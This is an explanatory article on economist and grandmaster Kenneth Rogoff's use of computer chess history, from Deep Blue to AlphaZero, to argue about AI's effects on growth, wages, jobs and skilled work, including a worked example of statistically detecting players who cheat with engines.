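# Kenneth Rogoff on what computer chess teaches about AI

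## Rogoff's chess career and how computers overtook people, 1970s to 2018

Kenneth Rogoff (born 1953) is an American economist at Harvard University, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund and a chess grandmaster. Grandmaster is the highest title in chess apart from world champion, and its holders keep it for life. Since the mid-2000s Rogoff has used the history of chess computers as evidence about artificial intelligence and how it may affect growth, wages, jobs and relations between states. Chess is useful evidence because computers passed the best human players in the 1990s, long before they came near experts in most other skilled work, which leaves a fairly long record of what happened afterwards.

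Rogoff recounts in *Biography* that he took up chess in earnest at 13. By 16 he was US under-21 champion, and he then missed most of his last two years of high school to live in Yugoslavia on prize money. At Yale he played only in the summers, yet he finished fifth, second and seventh in three US championships where nearly everyone else was a full-time professional. In 1976 he tied for 13th to 15th place in the Interzonal at Biel, Switzerland, a qualifying stage for the world championship. He became a grandmaster in 1978, when there were just over a hundred in the world. *A birthday chat with Ken Rogoff* (Peterson, 2018) puts him among the world's top 70 at his peak.

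Rogoff was slow to choose economics over chess. He entered graduate school at MIT, dropped out after a semester to play chess, and came back a year later. According to Harvard Magazine's *Kenneth S. Rogoff*, he eventually quit the game "cold turkey" and received his doctorate in 1980. He played little more than 300 tournament games in his whole career, about as many as a busy professional plays in two or three years.

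### The games against Greenblatt's program

While at MIT, Rogoff played several games against a program by Richard Greenblatt, a well-known hacker there. Greenblatt had wired a large custom-built box, used only to work out the legal moves in a position, into the university's mainframe. The program played like a top club player, and Rogoff beat it consistently but found the experience sobering. That level was typical of the time. IBM's company history *Deep Blue* records that programs of the 1970s won several amateur tournaments but that none approached grandmaster skill.

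Rogoff based his first forecast from chess on these games. In his 2018 column *Why human chess survives rise of the machines*, he wrote that he had guessed computers would end competitive chess, and that their rise was one of his main reasons for retiring. He also expected computers to improve faster than they did. He told Peterson of a related expectation, that growing knowledge and digital databases would lead to more and more draws in top chess.

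This account relies on Rogoff's own memory some forty years later, and as a young man he was torn between two careers and had other reasons to choose economics. His forecast, as he tells it, combined a claim about machines with a claim about people. Computers did overtake the best players two decades later, but professional chess survived.

### How a classic engine chooses a move

A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves. From Greenblatt's time until 2017, the strong engines all worked in broadly the same way. They searched through possible moves and replies, and used an evaluation function to score the position at the end of each sequence.

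The evaluation function is a weighted sum. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the version in Stockfish, a free engine that was then among the strongest in the world. Its programmers listed features of a position, such as the pieces on each side, the pawn structure, the safety of the kings and how freely the pieces can move. They gave each feature a weight, tuned partly by hand and partly by machine. The engine multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results to get a score. The score is usually given in pawns, so +1.0 means White's position is better by about the value of one pawn.

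Suppose White has three possible moves, A, B and C, and Black has three replies to each. The engine looks two moves deep, one by White and one by Black. The scores below are invented.

| White's move | Black's first reply | Second reply | Third reply | Worth of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| B | −1.0 | skipped | skipped | −1.0 at best |
| C | +0.6 | +0.4 | +2.0 | +0.4 |

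Black will pick the reply that is worst for White, so each of White's moves is worth only the lowest score in its row. Move C's row includes a +2.0, but Black has no reason to allow it, so C is worth +0.4. That is still higher than A's score, so the engine plays C. Taking the lowest score at Black's turn and the highest at White's is called minimax.

Once the engine finds a reply to B that leaves White at −1.0, it can stop examining B, because B cannot be better than −1.0 and A already guarantees +0.3. It skips the other two replies and scores seven positions instead of nine. This method, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the answer, but the number of positions it skips depends on the order in which the engine examines the moves. If the engine had started with C, it could have rejected both A and B after one reply each and scored only five positions.

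With thirty legal moves at each turn, a search four moves deep reaches 810,000 final positions. Alpha-beta needs to examine only about 1,800 of them if it tries the best move first at every turn. Engine programmers therefore put great effort into guessing which moves are good. They also added riskier cuts, which can occasionally discard a line that matters.

Scores are unreliable in the middle of a series of captures. If the search stops just after a queen has taken a defended pawn, the score includes the captured pawn but not the loss of the queen on the next move. Engines therefore play out captures until the position is quiet before they score it. They have no comparable method for slow advantages whose benefits appear beyond the depth of the search. The score can reflect those advantages only through its features, which people chose.

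### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue took this design about as far as 1990s hardware allowed. It ran on 32 processors and evaluated 200 million positions per second. A 1962 MIT program, one of the first to play a credible game, evaluated 1,100.

Deep Blue first played the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in Philadelphia in February 1996. It won the opening game, the first that any computer had won against a reigning champion under regular time controls, but Kasparov recovered and won the match 4–2. IBM's team then improved the evaluation function and the endgame databases and hired more grandmasters as advisers. In the rematch in New York in May 1997, Kasparov won the first game and Deep Blue the second. The next three games were drawn, and Deep Blue won the sixth to take the match 3.5–2.5.

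Deep Blue won its six-game match in 1997 by a single game, which is weak evidence that it was the stronger player. That year is the conventional date for when computers overtook people, and if it is wrong, it is wrong by only a few years. In 2018 Rogoff wrote that top players cannot easily beat their own phones.

### AlphaZero

In December 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced AlphaZero, a program that did not use the handcrafted features. It started with the rules of chess and no human games. Silver and colleagues built it from a neural network, a search guided by that network, and training in which the program plays against itself.

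The network takes in a position and assigns each legal move a probability, which is roughly how promising the move looks before any calculation. It also estimates how the game will end, as a number between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win).

The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, runs many short explorations from the current position. At each step, an exploration follows a move that has a high probability from the network, a good average result so far, or few earlier visits. When it reaches a new position, the network estimates the result, and that estimate enters the average of every move along the path. The search visits promising moves more often, and in match play AlphaZero makes the move with the most visits. A classic engine uses minimax, which takes the lowest or highest score instead of an average. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits a network, whose estimates are sometimes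 badly wrong, because the errors partly cancel, while minimax tends to carry the biggest error up to the final decision.

Training begins with random play. The program plays both sides of a game, running 800 explorations before each move. Afterwards the procedure adjusts the network so as to reduce this quantity:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π*(*a*) log *p*(*a*) + *c*‖*θ*‖²

In the first term, *z* is the actual result and *v* is the network's estimate. If the estimate was +0.2 and the game ended in a win (+1), the error is 0.8 squared, or 0.64, and training raises the estimate. The second term compares the network's probability *p* for each move *a* with *π*, the share of the search's visits that move received. If the network gave a move 10% and the search spent 60% of its visits there, training raises the 10%. The last term keeps the network's parameters, *θ*, from growing too large. Much of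 the improvement comes from the second term, because search finds better moves than the network's first guess, the network learns to guess those moves, and the next search starts from the improved guesses.

Training AlphaZero to play chess took about nine hours and 44 million games, which were generated on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. It passed Stockfish after four hours. Silver and colleagues list several earlier chess programs that also used neural networks. One reached strong grandmaster level, but none could compete with the best handcrafted engines.

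In the first match, AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games, drew 72 and lost none. It searched about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, objected to the match conditions in a statement that Doggers printed in *AlphaZero Chess*. Both programs had a fixed minute per move, which disabled the code that decides when Stockfish should take extra time. The version of Stockfish was a year old, ran on more parallel threads than anyone had properly tested, and had too little memory to store positions it had already analysed. Romstad also called the "four hours" highly misleading, given the hardware used. The American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura complained that AlphaZero ran on a supercomputer and Stockfish on what amounted to a laptop. The laptop comparison was unfair, since Stockfish ran 64 threads and few laptops in 2017 did,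 but the two programs did run on very different machines.

The rerun addressed most of these points. Silver, Hubert and colleagues described it in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, published in *Science* in December 2018. They gave each side three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move and ran Stockfish on 44 processor cores. ChessBase, a chess news site, reported that Stockfish now had 32 gigabytes of memory for stored positions, up from one in the 2017 preprint. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It searched 60,000 positions per second, while Stockfish searched 60 million. AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening book, and it beat the standard version when given a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

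Romstad had correctly predicted many more draws under normal conditions. Their share rose from 72% to 84%. AlphaZero's lead shrank from about 100 points to about 50 on the Elo scale, which turns expected scores into rating points. So the 2017 match exaggerated the gap, but AlphaZero was still the stronger program.

Chess players were more impressed by how AlphaZero won. In the ninth of the ten games in the preprint, it gave up a bishop for a pawn on move 30, with the material otherwise level. The two programs traded queens nine moves later, which normally favours the side with the extra piece. AlphaZero's king and pawns then hemmed in Black's pieces, and it won on move 52. Mackenzie (2017), in *How AlphaZero Wins*, studied three of the ten games and found that in each one AlphaZero sacrificed a piece for a return that became fully clear only 15 or 20 moves later. The French grandmaster Maxime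 Vachier-Lagrave told Doggers that in most of the games he had seen, Stockfish's scores showed no trouble for about 20 moves, and then its position quickly collapsed.

This is consistent with how the two programs evaluated positions. Stockfish gave a bishop a value that its programmers had tuned, and a long squeeze could outweigh the bishop only if it affected other features that the program scored. AlphaZero's network had learned only from results, so it valued a bishop by how much it tended to contribute to winning from that kind of position. The printed games are a selection, though, so they cannot be used to estimate how often AlphaZero played this way. Rogoff later drew a lesson about war from aggressive play by chess computers.

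In a 2023 television interview, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Ken Rogoff on chess and AI* (2023), Rogoff said, without naming AlphaZero, that computers had found "wellsprings of creativity" in positions people thought boring. He thought Bobby Fischer might have given him a draw in some of those positions in 1975.

DeepMind used the same method to train AlphaZero to master chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but it trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. This limit on AlphaZero's generality matters for any argument from chess to other work.

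### Engines and the best players now

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, but volunteers rebuilt it from the papers as Leela Chess Zero. In 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to its evaluation function while keeping the fast alpha-beta search. They describe version 18, from January 2026, as stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware. Version 19 followed later that year and gained up to 44 Elo points over version 18 in their tests. That gain is nearly as large as AlphaZero's lead in the 2018 match, though the test conditions were different.

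Magnus Carlsen still led the human list in December 2026 at 2804, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026), with Nakamura and Fabiano Caruana 12 points behind. Engine ratings come from games between engines, so the gap between an engine's rating and a human's means little. Handicap matches measure the difference more directly. Nakamura played blitz, with a few minutes per player, against versions of Leela that started a piece down. As Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, he lost 14–2 when Leela began without a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it began without a rook. A rook is normally a decisive advantage between grandmasters, and Nakamura would surely have done better with hours to think instead of minutes. At a handicap tournament described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), every player who beat the engine from a rook up scored at least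 97% for accuracy, as measured with Stockfish. By March 2026 the project was offering $300 to the first strong titled player to win a 30-game blitz match in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight.

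## The first lessons: globalization, growth and the wages of skilled workers, 2005 to 2012

Rogoff first used computer chess as evidence about the economy in "Artificial Intelligence and Globalization", a column for Project Syndicate, which supplies commentary to newspapers. It probably appeared in October 2005. It was number 13 in a series that ran monthly from number 64 in January 2010 to number 82 in July 2011, and counting back at that rate gives that date. It was certainly out by 23 March 2006, when a reader commented on a post about it at Econlib (2006), an economics website.

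### AI against India and China

The conventional wisdom of the time was that competition from India and China would shape jobs and wages in the twenty-first century more than anything else. Rogoff wondered whether AI might matter more, even within the next few decades. Computers had gone from clearly inferior to better than the world champion at chess faster than the players expected, so they might overtake people at other skills just as suddenly. Chess was evidence of how fast machines can improve, but his reason for ranking AI above trade came from the history of wages. He argued that technology had affected wages much more than trade had in the twentieth century.

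Some readers overstated Rogoff's claim. Marginal Revolution's *AI, Consciousness and Robot Outsourcing* (2006) said he thought cheap AI would cause far greater upheavals than cheap Asian labour, though he had mostly posed this as a question. Econlib used the column to argue against Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist who had forecast that globalization would cause rapid structural change.

For the next ten years or so, trade looked like the bigger force. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues later estimated that competition from Chinese imports led to the loss of at least two million US jobs between 1999 and 2011. Nobody has found an effect of AI on that scale in the same years. Rogoff has kept to his view, and the "next few decades" it covered are not over. In the Oliver Wyman Forum interview *Economist Sees Warning Signs Amid The Stock Market Rally* (2025), he said that even in the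 short term AI would affect the labour force more than globalization, and that it would destabilize politics in a similar way.

The column may also have separated AI from globalization too sharply. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, argue that labour-saving technology could reverse the gains that poorer countries made by joining the world economy. In that case, AI would affect wages in India and China partly by undoing their gains from trade.

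### A Turing test over the chessboard

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test of machine intelligence. A questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, without seeing either, and tries to work out which is which. The questioner may raise any subject, and Turing's examples included requests for a sonnet, a sum and a move in a chess endgame.

Rogoff regarded a chess game as "a conversation of sorts". As a professional player, he could tell a lot about people's personalities from a few of their games. Until shortly before the column, he could also tell a computer from a person, but by the time he wrote it he could not easily do so over a small number of internet games. Programs could imitate famous players, including their flaws, well enough to fool anyone but an expert. He concluded that ordinary chess software came "awfully close" to passing Turing's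 test.

The chess test was much weaker than Turing's. Someone who makes 40 moves, each chosen from about 30 legal ones, conveys at most about 200 bits, which is what a computer typically uses to store 25 letters. Turing's questioner can also change the subject to catch the machine out, whereas Rogoff could only play chess. To look human, an engine only has to choose a weaker move now and then and adjust how it scores positions to match the player it is copying.

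Machines passed the two tests about twenty years apart. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had judges hold five-minute typed conversations with a person and a machine at once. When they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona, the judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. GPT-4.5, a language model that learned from text, had almost nothing in common with the chess programs Rogoff played.

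### Pocket professors

Late in the column, Rogoff wrote that he did not feel safe as an economics professor. He had "no doubt" that sometime later this century people would buy pocket professors as easily as they could already buy a pocket chess computer.

Jason Furman, a Harvard colleague of Rogoff's, chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers from 2013 to 2017. The council advises the president and has a staff of about 35, including some ten senior economists, many of them professors on leave. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimated that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council did under him. He had also worked there as a junior under President Clinton, tracking data and drafting memos, reports and speeches. He thinks AI directed by senior people could do 95% of that job, with the other 5% including errands such as fetching Joseph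 Stiglitz a new tie.

Furman thinks the chair's job is safer because it consists mostly of meetings, briefings, speeches and testimony to Congress. He does not think seniority itself protects anyone. Junior staff at the National Economic Council, which manages the White House policy process, may be safer than senior economists at his old council because they spend their days running meetings and building coalitions.

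Furman's essay is a thought experiment with almost no data, and he reports that many friends and former colleagues reacted badly to an earlier version of the claim. But he knows both jobs from experience, and he has built a system that turns a short prompt into an economics paper in two to ten hours. If he is even roughly right, "later this century" was too cautious for the written part of an economist's work. The chess analogy only goes so far, because a tournament player's whole job is to choose moves, and a program that chooses better moves can do all of it. Progress in computer chess is no reason to expect machines to take over the other parts of an economist's job.

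### The decade of "escape velocity"

In January 2010, with rich economies still weak after the financial crisis, Rogoff (2010) made a bolder forecast in *Grandmasters and Global Growth*, betting that in the coming decade AI would hit "escape velocity" and begin to have an economic impact on a par with the rise of India and China. His evidence was computer chess since 1997, where people had learned from the machines but the machines had improved much faster. His forecast was conditional on there being no further deep financial crises and on politicians not standing in the way.

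Alvin Roth, an economist known for designing markets, was "a bit skeptical". He wrote in Market Designer's *Ken Rogoff on grandmasters and growth* (2010) that AI had been seen as the next big thing for decades, and he recalled the expert systems of an earlier boom. He conceded that cheap machine translation had improved a lot.

The bet proved correct as a forecast about research. In autumn 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the main image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. Its win set off a rush into deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and AlphaZero followed in 2017.

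Rogoff's forecast about growth failed. Output per hour in American business grew by a little over 1% a year in the 2010s, compared with nearly 3% from 1995 to 2005. China alone accounted for about a third of world growth in the decade, and AI contributed nothing comparable. Rogoff had assumed there would be no further financial crisis, and he could point to the euro crisis as one, but that hardly explains slow American productivity growth in 2016 or 2017.

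A simple rule from growth accounting shows how research can advance quickly without growth speeding up. The gain in output is roughly the cost saving multiplied by the share of the economy where firms make the saving. If AI cut costs by 25% in work that made up 4% of the economy, output would rise by about 1%, or 0.1 percentage points a year over a decade. In the 2010s the share was small because businesses used AI mainly for things like search, advertising and translation, whereas a chess engine has its full effect on the day someone installs it.

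Rogoff later revised his timing. In *Economists vs. Scientists on Long-Term Growth*, Rogoff (2018) complained that most forecasters had shrugged off advances such as DeepMind's chess program, and he thought a significant pickup in productivity growth was quite plausible over the next five years. The pandemic then distorted the figures so much that those years are a poor test of his forecast. American productivity grew somewhat faster than in the 2010s but more slowly than from 1995 to 2005.

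In his 2010 column, Rogoff was much too early about growth, but he also greatly underestimated how soon computers would drive taxis. He thought they might be doing so, and performing routine surgery, in 50 years. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 and has since expanded to other American cities, though human drivers still carry most taxi passengers in the world. Surgery has changed more slowly, and surgeons still control most of the robots they operate with. Computer chess showed how suddenly machines can acquire a skill, but it offered very little guidance on how long businesses would take to use it.

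He also gave a doubtful explanation of why engines had become so strong. Besides faster processors, he credited huge databases of grandmaster games, which programs used to work out which moves were most likely to succeed. Databases did help Deep Blue, whose team used 700,000 games to steer its opening play towards moves that strong players had chosen and won with. But games soon reach positions that are not in any database, and an engine then depends on its search and evaluation function, which produced most of the improvement after 1997. AlphaZero later used no human games at all.

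In other work too, experts keep some bargaining power if machines need a steady supply of their decisions to learn from, but they have none if machines can learn by playing against themselves, as chess engines eventually did. Language models learn first from enormous amounts of human writing, so they are closer to what Rogoff described in 2010 than chess engines ever were.

### Will machines make skill cheaper?

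In *Technology and Inequality*, Rogoff (2011) disagreed with the many commentators who expected technology and globalization to keep widening the gap between high and low earners, which had been growing in many countries for about thirty years. He focused on the skill premium, the extra pay that highly skilled workers earn over less skilled ones. The larger the premium, he argued, the more a firm saves by finding a substitute for skilled people, and the more effort inventors will put into providing one. He expected that many skills that seem precious would eventually become commodities and the premium would shrink. He thought this might take many decades, or much less time if AI drove the next wave of innovation.

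His main example was chess. In the eighteenth century, a touring "automaton" called the Turk beat famous opponents with a human player hidden inside it. Now cheats were doing the reverse, passing off a machine's moves as their own. Cheap software now had a skill that had taken people most of their youth to acquire.

Computer chess shows that a machine can take over a rare skill, but not that high pay leads anyone to build the machine, since nobody built Deep Blue to save on grandmasters' fees. Researchers took up chess because they saw it as a test of intelligence, and IBM also wanted the publicity.

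Rogoff based his argument about the incentive on commodity prices. He and Kenneth Froot, a Harvard colleague, had studied prices over 700 years and found that the relative prices of grains, metals and other basic goods tended to return to a long-run average. They conjectured that inventors gave a good more attention when it became expensive. *The Law of One Price Over 700 Years*, which Rogoff (2025) lists as a version of this work with Michael Kim as a third author, is mainly about a different question, whether the same good cost the same in England and Holland. The pattern in the column also has a simpler explanation, which is that farmers plant more wheat when wheat is expensive. Similarly, when skilled labour is expensive, more people go to college, which lowers the premium without any invention.

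Whether technology lowers the premium depends on what inventors make. Take an economy with 100 skilled and 100 unskilled workers, in which skilled workers earn twice as much. Let *S* be the amount of skilled work done, by people or machines, and *L* the amount of unskilled work. A standard formula for the relative price of a unit of skilled work is then

price = 2 × (*L* / *S*)^(1/σ)

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily employers can use one kind of work in place of the other. Here it is 2. All the numbers are invented.

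| Case | Skilled work, *S* | Price per unit | Units per skilled worker | Skilled wage (unskilled = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 2.00 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Machines do the work of 44 skilled people | 144 | 1.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| A tool makes each skilled worker 44% more productive | 144 | 1.67 | 1.44 | 2.40 |

The machines and the tool add the same amount of skilled work and lower its price equally. Skilled workers' wage falls when they compete with the machines, but rises when they have the tool, because each of them can sell more work. The tool raises their wage only if σ is above 1. If σ were 0.5, the price would fall so far that even workers with the tool would earn only 1.39. Most estimates of σ for workers with and without college degrees lie between about 1.4 and 2, so a tool of this kind would normally widen the wage gap between the two groups.

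Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, gave a reason to expect inventors to make such tools. In papers of 1998 and 2002 on what he called directed technical change, he argued that high prices draw inventors towards scarce kinds of work, but that a large number of potential users draws them towards abundant workers, because they can sell more of each tool. In his model the number of users matters more whenever σ is above 1. As colleges turn out more graduates, inventors make more things for graduates to use, and the premium can rise even though graduates have become more common. Acemoglu offered this to explain why the American premium fell in the 1970s, when large numbers of graduates entered the labour market, and then rose steeply in the 1980s.

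Neither argument predicted the years since 2011 very well. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the typical full-time worker with a bachelor's degree earned 65% more than one with only a high-school diploma in 2011, and 66% more in 2024. Rogoff was right that it would be foolish to extrapolate the previous decades' rise in this pay gap, but the fall he thought market forces might bring had not happened by 2024. AI explains little of the levelling off, since most of it came before employers had any AI that could do a graduate's work.

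Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents became faster and better, while the best agents got slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. The assistant had learned from past conversations and seems to have passed on the habits of the best agents. In the example above, helping weaker agents in this way is like letting 20 unskilled workers do skilled work, which would lower the skilled wage from 2.00 to 1.63.

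That is good evidence for Rogoff's side, but it comes from one job at one company. Nicholas Otis and colleagues found the opposite in an experiment with small-business owners in Kenya. An AI adviser helped owners who were already doing well, while struggling owners did worse with it, apparently because they asked for help with harder problems. AI seems to narrow gaps in performance when it can supply the answer, but to widen them when people must judge which advice to follow.

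A smaller skill premium would not necessarily make society more equal, either. In the example, 22% of all income goes to the owners of the machines that do the work of 44 skilled people. In 2011 Rogoff wanted progressive taxes but rejected the view that governments would have to intervene radically. By 2018 he was writing, in a passage reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, that labour's share of income was falling relative to capital's and that governments needed to redistribute more.

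Rogoff has also become less hopeful about poorer countries. In 2011 he expected technology to make at least basic college courses cheap everywhere, and thought this could profoundly affect inequality. In *Who are the likely winners and losers in the AI race?* (2026), he warns that some governments may face mass job losses without the tax revenue or administrative capacity to deal with them.

### Chess teachers and the Oxford debate

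In October 2012 Rogoff turned from wages to jobs in a column titled "King Ludd is Still Dead", after the mythical leader of the English machine-breakers. In the column, which the World Economic Forum retitled *The impact of technology on employment* (Rogoff, 2012), he made a rough estimate that technology could easily eliminate five to ten million jobs a year worldwide. He still saw no sign of a massive rise in unemployment over the next few decades, because markets had been so good at creating other work.

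Rogoff called chess a "peculiar but perhaps instructive" example. After Deep Blue's victory, sponsors had balked at paying millions for a match between two humans when the real champion was a computer. The top few players still earned a very good living, though less than at the peak. Second-tier players made much less from tournaments and exhibitions, after inflation, than in the 1970s. Yet more people than ever made a living from chess. Computer programs and online play had helped make the game popular with children, whose parents paid for lessons. Rogoff said thousands of players now earned good incomes from teaching, whereas only a few hundred could once make a living as professionals. Good teachers in many American cities charged $100 to $150 an hour or more. One grandmaster who had vowed never to teach children "how horsey moves" was now doing so, and earning more than he ever had as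 a competitor.

These are one well-connected insider's impressions, and Rogoff admitted that he had vastly oversimplified the market. They do add something to his argument of the year before. He thought technology might have made chess incomes more equal, since second-tier players who taught well often earned as much as top tournament players. But that happened because the weaker professionals took up teaching, which depends more on patience with young children than on playing strength. Rogoff blamed the high unemployment of 2012 mainly on the financial crisis and expected it to subside in the short term. It did, and by 2019 the American rate was at its lowest for about fifty years.

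A month later Rogoff met Garry Kasparov in person, at an Oxford Union debate on 9 November about whether decades of technological stagnation had caused the growth crisis (Oxford Martin School, *The Innovation Enigma*, 2012). Kasparov and the technology investor Peter Thiel argued that it had. Rogoff and Mark Shuttleworth, an encryption entrepreneur, opposed them. Kasparov asked what the iPhone 5 added to anyone's capabilities, and argued that most of the science behind modern computing had been settled by the 1970s.

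Rogoff told the Oliver Wyman Forum in 2025 that he had answered Garry Kasparov, whom Deep Blue had beaten, with the example of chess. AI had made astounding progress there, and he asked why the same would not happen elsewhere. This does not seem to have been central to his case, because his column on the debate the following month leaves out computer chess. In *Innovation crisis or financial crisis?*, Rogoff (2012) argued instead that unemployment, house prices and debt in the slump resembled those after dozens of earlier financial crises. On innovation, he cited his scientist colleagues' excitement about nanotechnology, neuroscience and energy.

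Rogoff was closer to right about innovation. AlexNet had won its contest only weeks before the debate. Kasparov had a point that the underlying science was old, since researchers had worked out the main ideas behind such networks by the end of the 1980s, but combining those ideas with faster chips and more data produced substantial progress. Rogoff's early optimism about growth held up less well. Productivity stayed weak for years after the banks had recovered, which a financial crisis alone does not easily explain. Rogoff had allowed for something like this in his December column, where he found it easy to imagine growth running a percentage point below normal for another decade. That view was much less optimistic than the one he held in January 2010, and closer to what happened.

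## Why people still play chess, and what that says about jobs, 2018 to 2026

In November 2018 Magnus Carlsen of Norway defended his world title in London against the American Fabiano Caruana. They drew all twelve games of classical chess, the slow form in which a game can last several hours, and Carlsen then won the faster tie-break games 3–0. Rogoff loved the match. In the column where he recalled his games against Greenblatt's program, he wrote that the match offered some hope to people anxious about AI and the future of work, because chess between people had thrived even though machines had outplayed them for two decades.

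For a while Deep Blue seemed to have hurt professional players by putting off sponsors, though sponsors had another reason to hesitate. A planned title match between Kasparov and Alexei Shirov fell through for lack of money, but Kasparov had broken with the International Chess Federation in 1993 and taken his title with him, so organizers were asking sponsors to back one of two rival champions. He finally defended his title in 2000, for a prize fund of $2 million. Prize money for title matches has not fully recovered. Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played for $3 million in 1990, more than $7 million in 2024 prices, while the 2024 match paid $2.5 million.

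### Why the game survived

Rogoff combined several explanations, and not all of them apply to other work. The simplest is that people like watching people. He compared the twelve draws to a great scoreless football match, in which the near-misses add to the suspense. Engines play each other on public websites day and night at a far higher standard, but their audience is tiny by comparison. Engines have also made human games easier to follow, because viewers who cannot judge a position can read the engine's score beside the board. Prospect's *Escaping checkmate* reports 14 million page views on Chess.com for the 2016 title match. *Diversifying AI* (2023) attributes the game's later boom to online play during the pandemic, the Netflix series *The Queen's Gambit* and streamers, none of which had much to do with how well machines play.

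Computers also spread training around the world. Rogoff told the economist Tyler Cowen in Conversations with Tyler's *Kenneth Rogoff on Monetary Moves, Fiscal Gambits, and Classical Chess* (2025) that having no coach to organize information for him as a junior was a big disadvantage. Databases removed much of that disadvantage. Kasparov helped design the first chess database for personal computers, and he recalled in MIT Technology Review's *I was there when AI mastered chess* (2022) that it made his handwritten notebooks obsolete. In 2018 Rogoff pointed to Viswanathan Anand of India, the champion before Carlsen, and to Ding Liren of China, whom he expected to be the next challenger. Anand is a weaker example, because he was already good enough to challenge Kasparov in 1995, when software helped much less. Ding had to wait until 2023, when he won the title after Carlsen gave it up. Gukesh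 Dommaraju of India took it from him a year later. World Chess' *Gukesh vs Sindarov* (2026) billed Gukesh's defence in Geneva, against Javokhir Sindarov of Uzbekistan, as the youngest title match ever.

Rogoff's next reason is that knowing an engine's top move is often no use to a player who cannot follow the analysis behind it. Players sometimes say that they chose "the best human move" instead. Suppose an engine scores one move at +0.8, provided White then finds five difficult moves in a row, and scores a simpler move at +0.4. A player with an 80% chance of finding each difficult move will find all five only about a third of the time, and should probably play the simpler one. Engines choose differently from people even when programmers weaken them. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), weakened engines predicted amateurs' moves less well than a network trained on amateurs'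 games. But the difficulty of following an engine's analysis protects players only because they have to play the next move themselves. An office worker who gets a good answer from a machine can usually hand it over without understanding the reasoning.

The rules against machines probably matter most. Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move, is the closest thing to a test of this, because its federation allows engines. Nearly every top-level correspondence game now ends in a draw, and few outsiders follow the games. In ordinary tournaments, players hand in their phones and sometimes pass through scanners, and organizers have abolished the long breaks in which a player could consult a computer. Carlsen and Caruana played behind one-way glass so that nobody in the audience could signal to them.

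### Catching a player who uses an engine

Officials can also compare a suspect's moves with an engine's choices. An analyst first excludes the opening moves, which players may memorize, and positions with only one sensible move. A statistical model then estimates how often an honest player of the same strength would pick the engine's first choice in the remaining positions.

Suppose the model expects a match in 55% of positions, and the player matches the engine in 105 out of 150. The expected number is 150 × 0.55 = 82.5. If the positions are independent of one another, the standard deviation, which measures how far the count typically strays by chance, is √(150 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 6.1. The player's score is therefore

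*z* = (105 − 82.5) / 6.1 ≈ 3.7

standard deviations above expectation. An honest player would do this well about once in 8,000 samples of that size.

The chance that a player with this score is innocent depends on how common cheating is, and it can be much higher than 1 in 8,000. Suppose officials screen 80,000 performances, 80 of them by cheats, and half of those 80 score this high. The officials will catch 40 cheats and also flag about 10 honest players, so one flagged player in five is innocent. If only 8 of the performances were by cheats, the officials would catch 4 cheats and flag the same 10 honest players, so most of the flagged players would be innocent.

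The result also depends heavily on the 55%. If these positions were easier than the model assumed and the true figure was 60%, the score would fall to 2.5 standard deviations, which about one honest sample in 160 would reach. A careful cheat can also escape the test. Someone who consults an engine on 10 of the 150 moves gains only four or five extra matches, and one hint at the right moment can decide a game between grandmasters. A high score is a good reason to search a player for a device, but on its own it is weak grounds for a ban. In the 2011 column, which ChessBase reprinted, Rogoff mentioned that schools were using computers to catch plagiarism. A teacher can point to the copied passage instead of relying on a probability, as a chess official must with this test.

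### More ideas, and more homework

In the 2023 television interview that Marginal Revolution excerpted, Rogoff drew on the chess experience to forecast that AI would advance "faster than you think" and for longer, but would not necessarily be as detrimental as people feared. He expected applications like ChatGPT to be unrecognizable within five years, and they were in less than four. In October 2026 Furman said that if he were running the Council of Economic Advisers again, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose current AI systems over 20 staff economists.

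Rogoff also said that computers had not brought the extra draws he once expected. The results of world championship matches mostly support him. The table counts only classical games and leaves out the years when there were rival champions.

| Title matches | Games | Draws | Share drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 to 1990 (eight matches) | 214 | 146 | 68% |
| 2008 to 2018 (seven matches) | 80 | 60 | 75% |
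| 2021 to 2024 (three matches) | 39 | 24 | 62% |

These samples are small, and matches between two equally strong players who are afraid of losing are not typical of top chess. Karpov and Kasparov drew 40 of the 48 games in their 1984–85 match, and without that match the first figure would be 64%. Draws may have become more common for a while, but they have not replaced decisive games.

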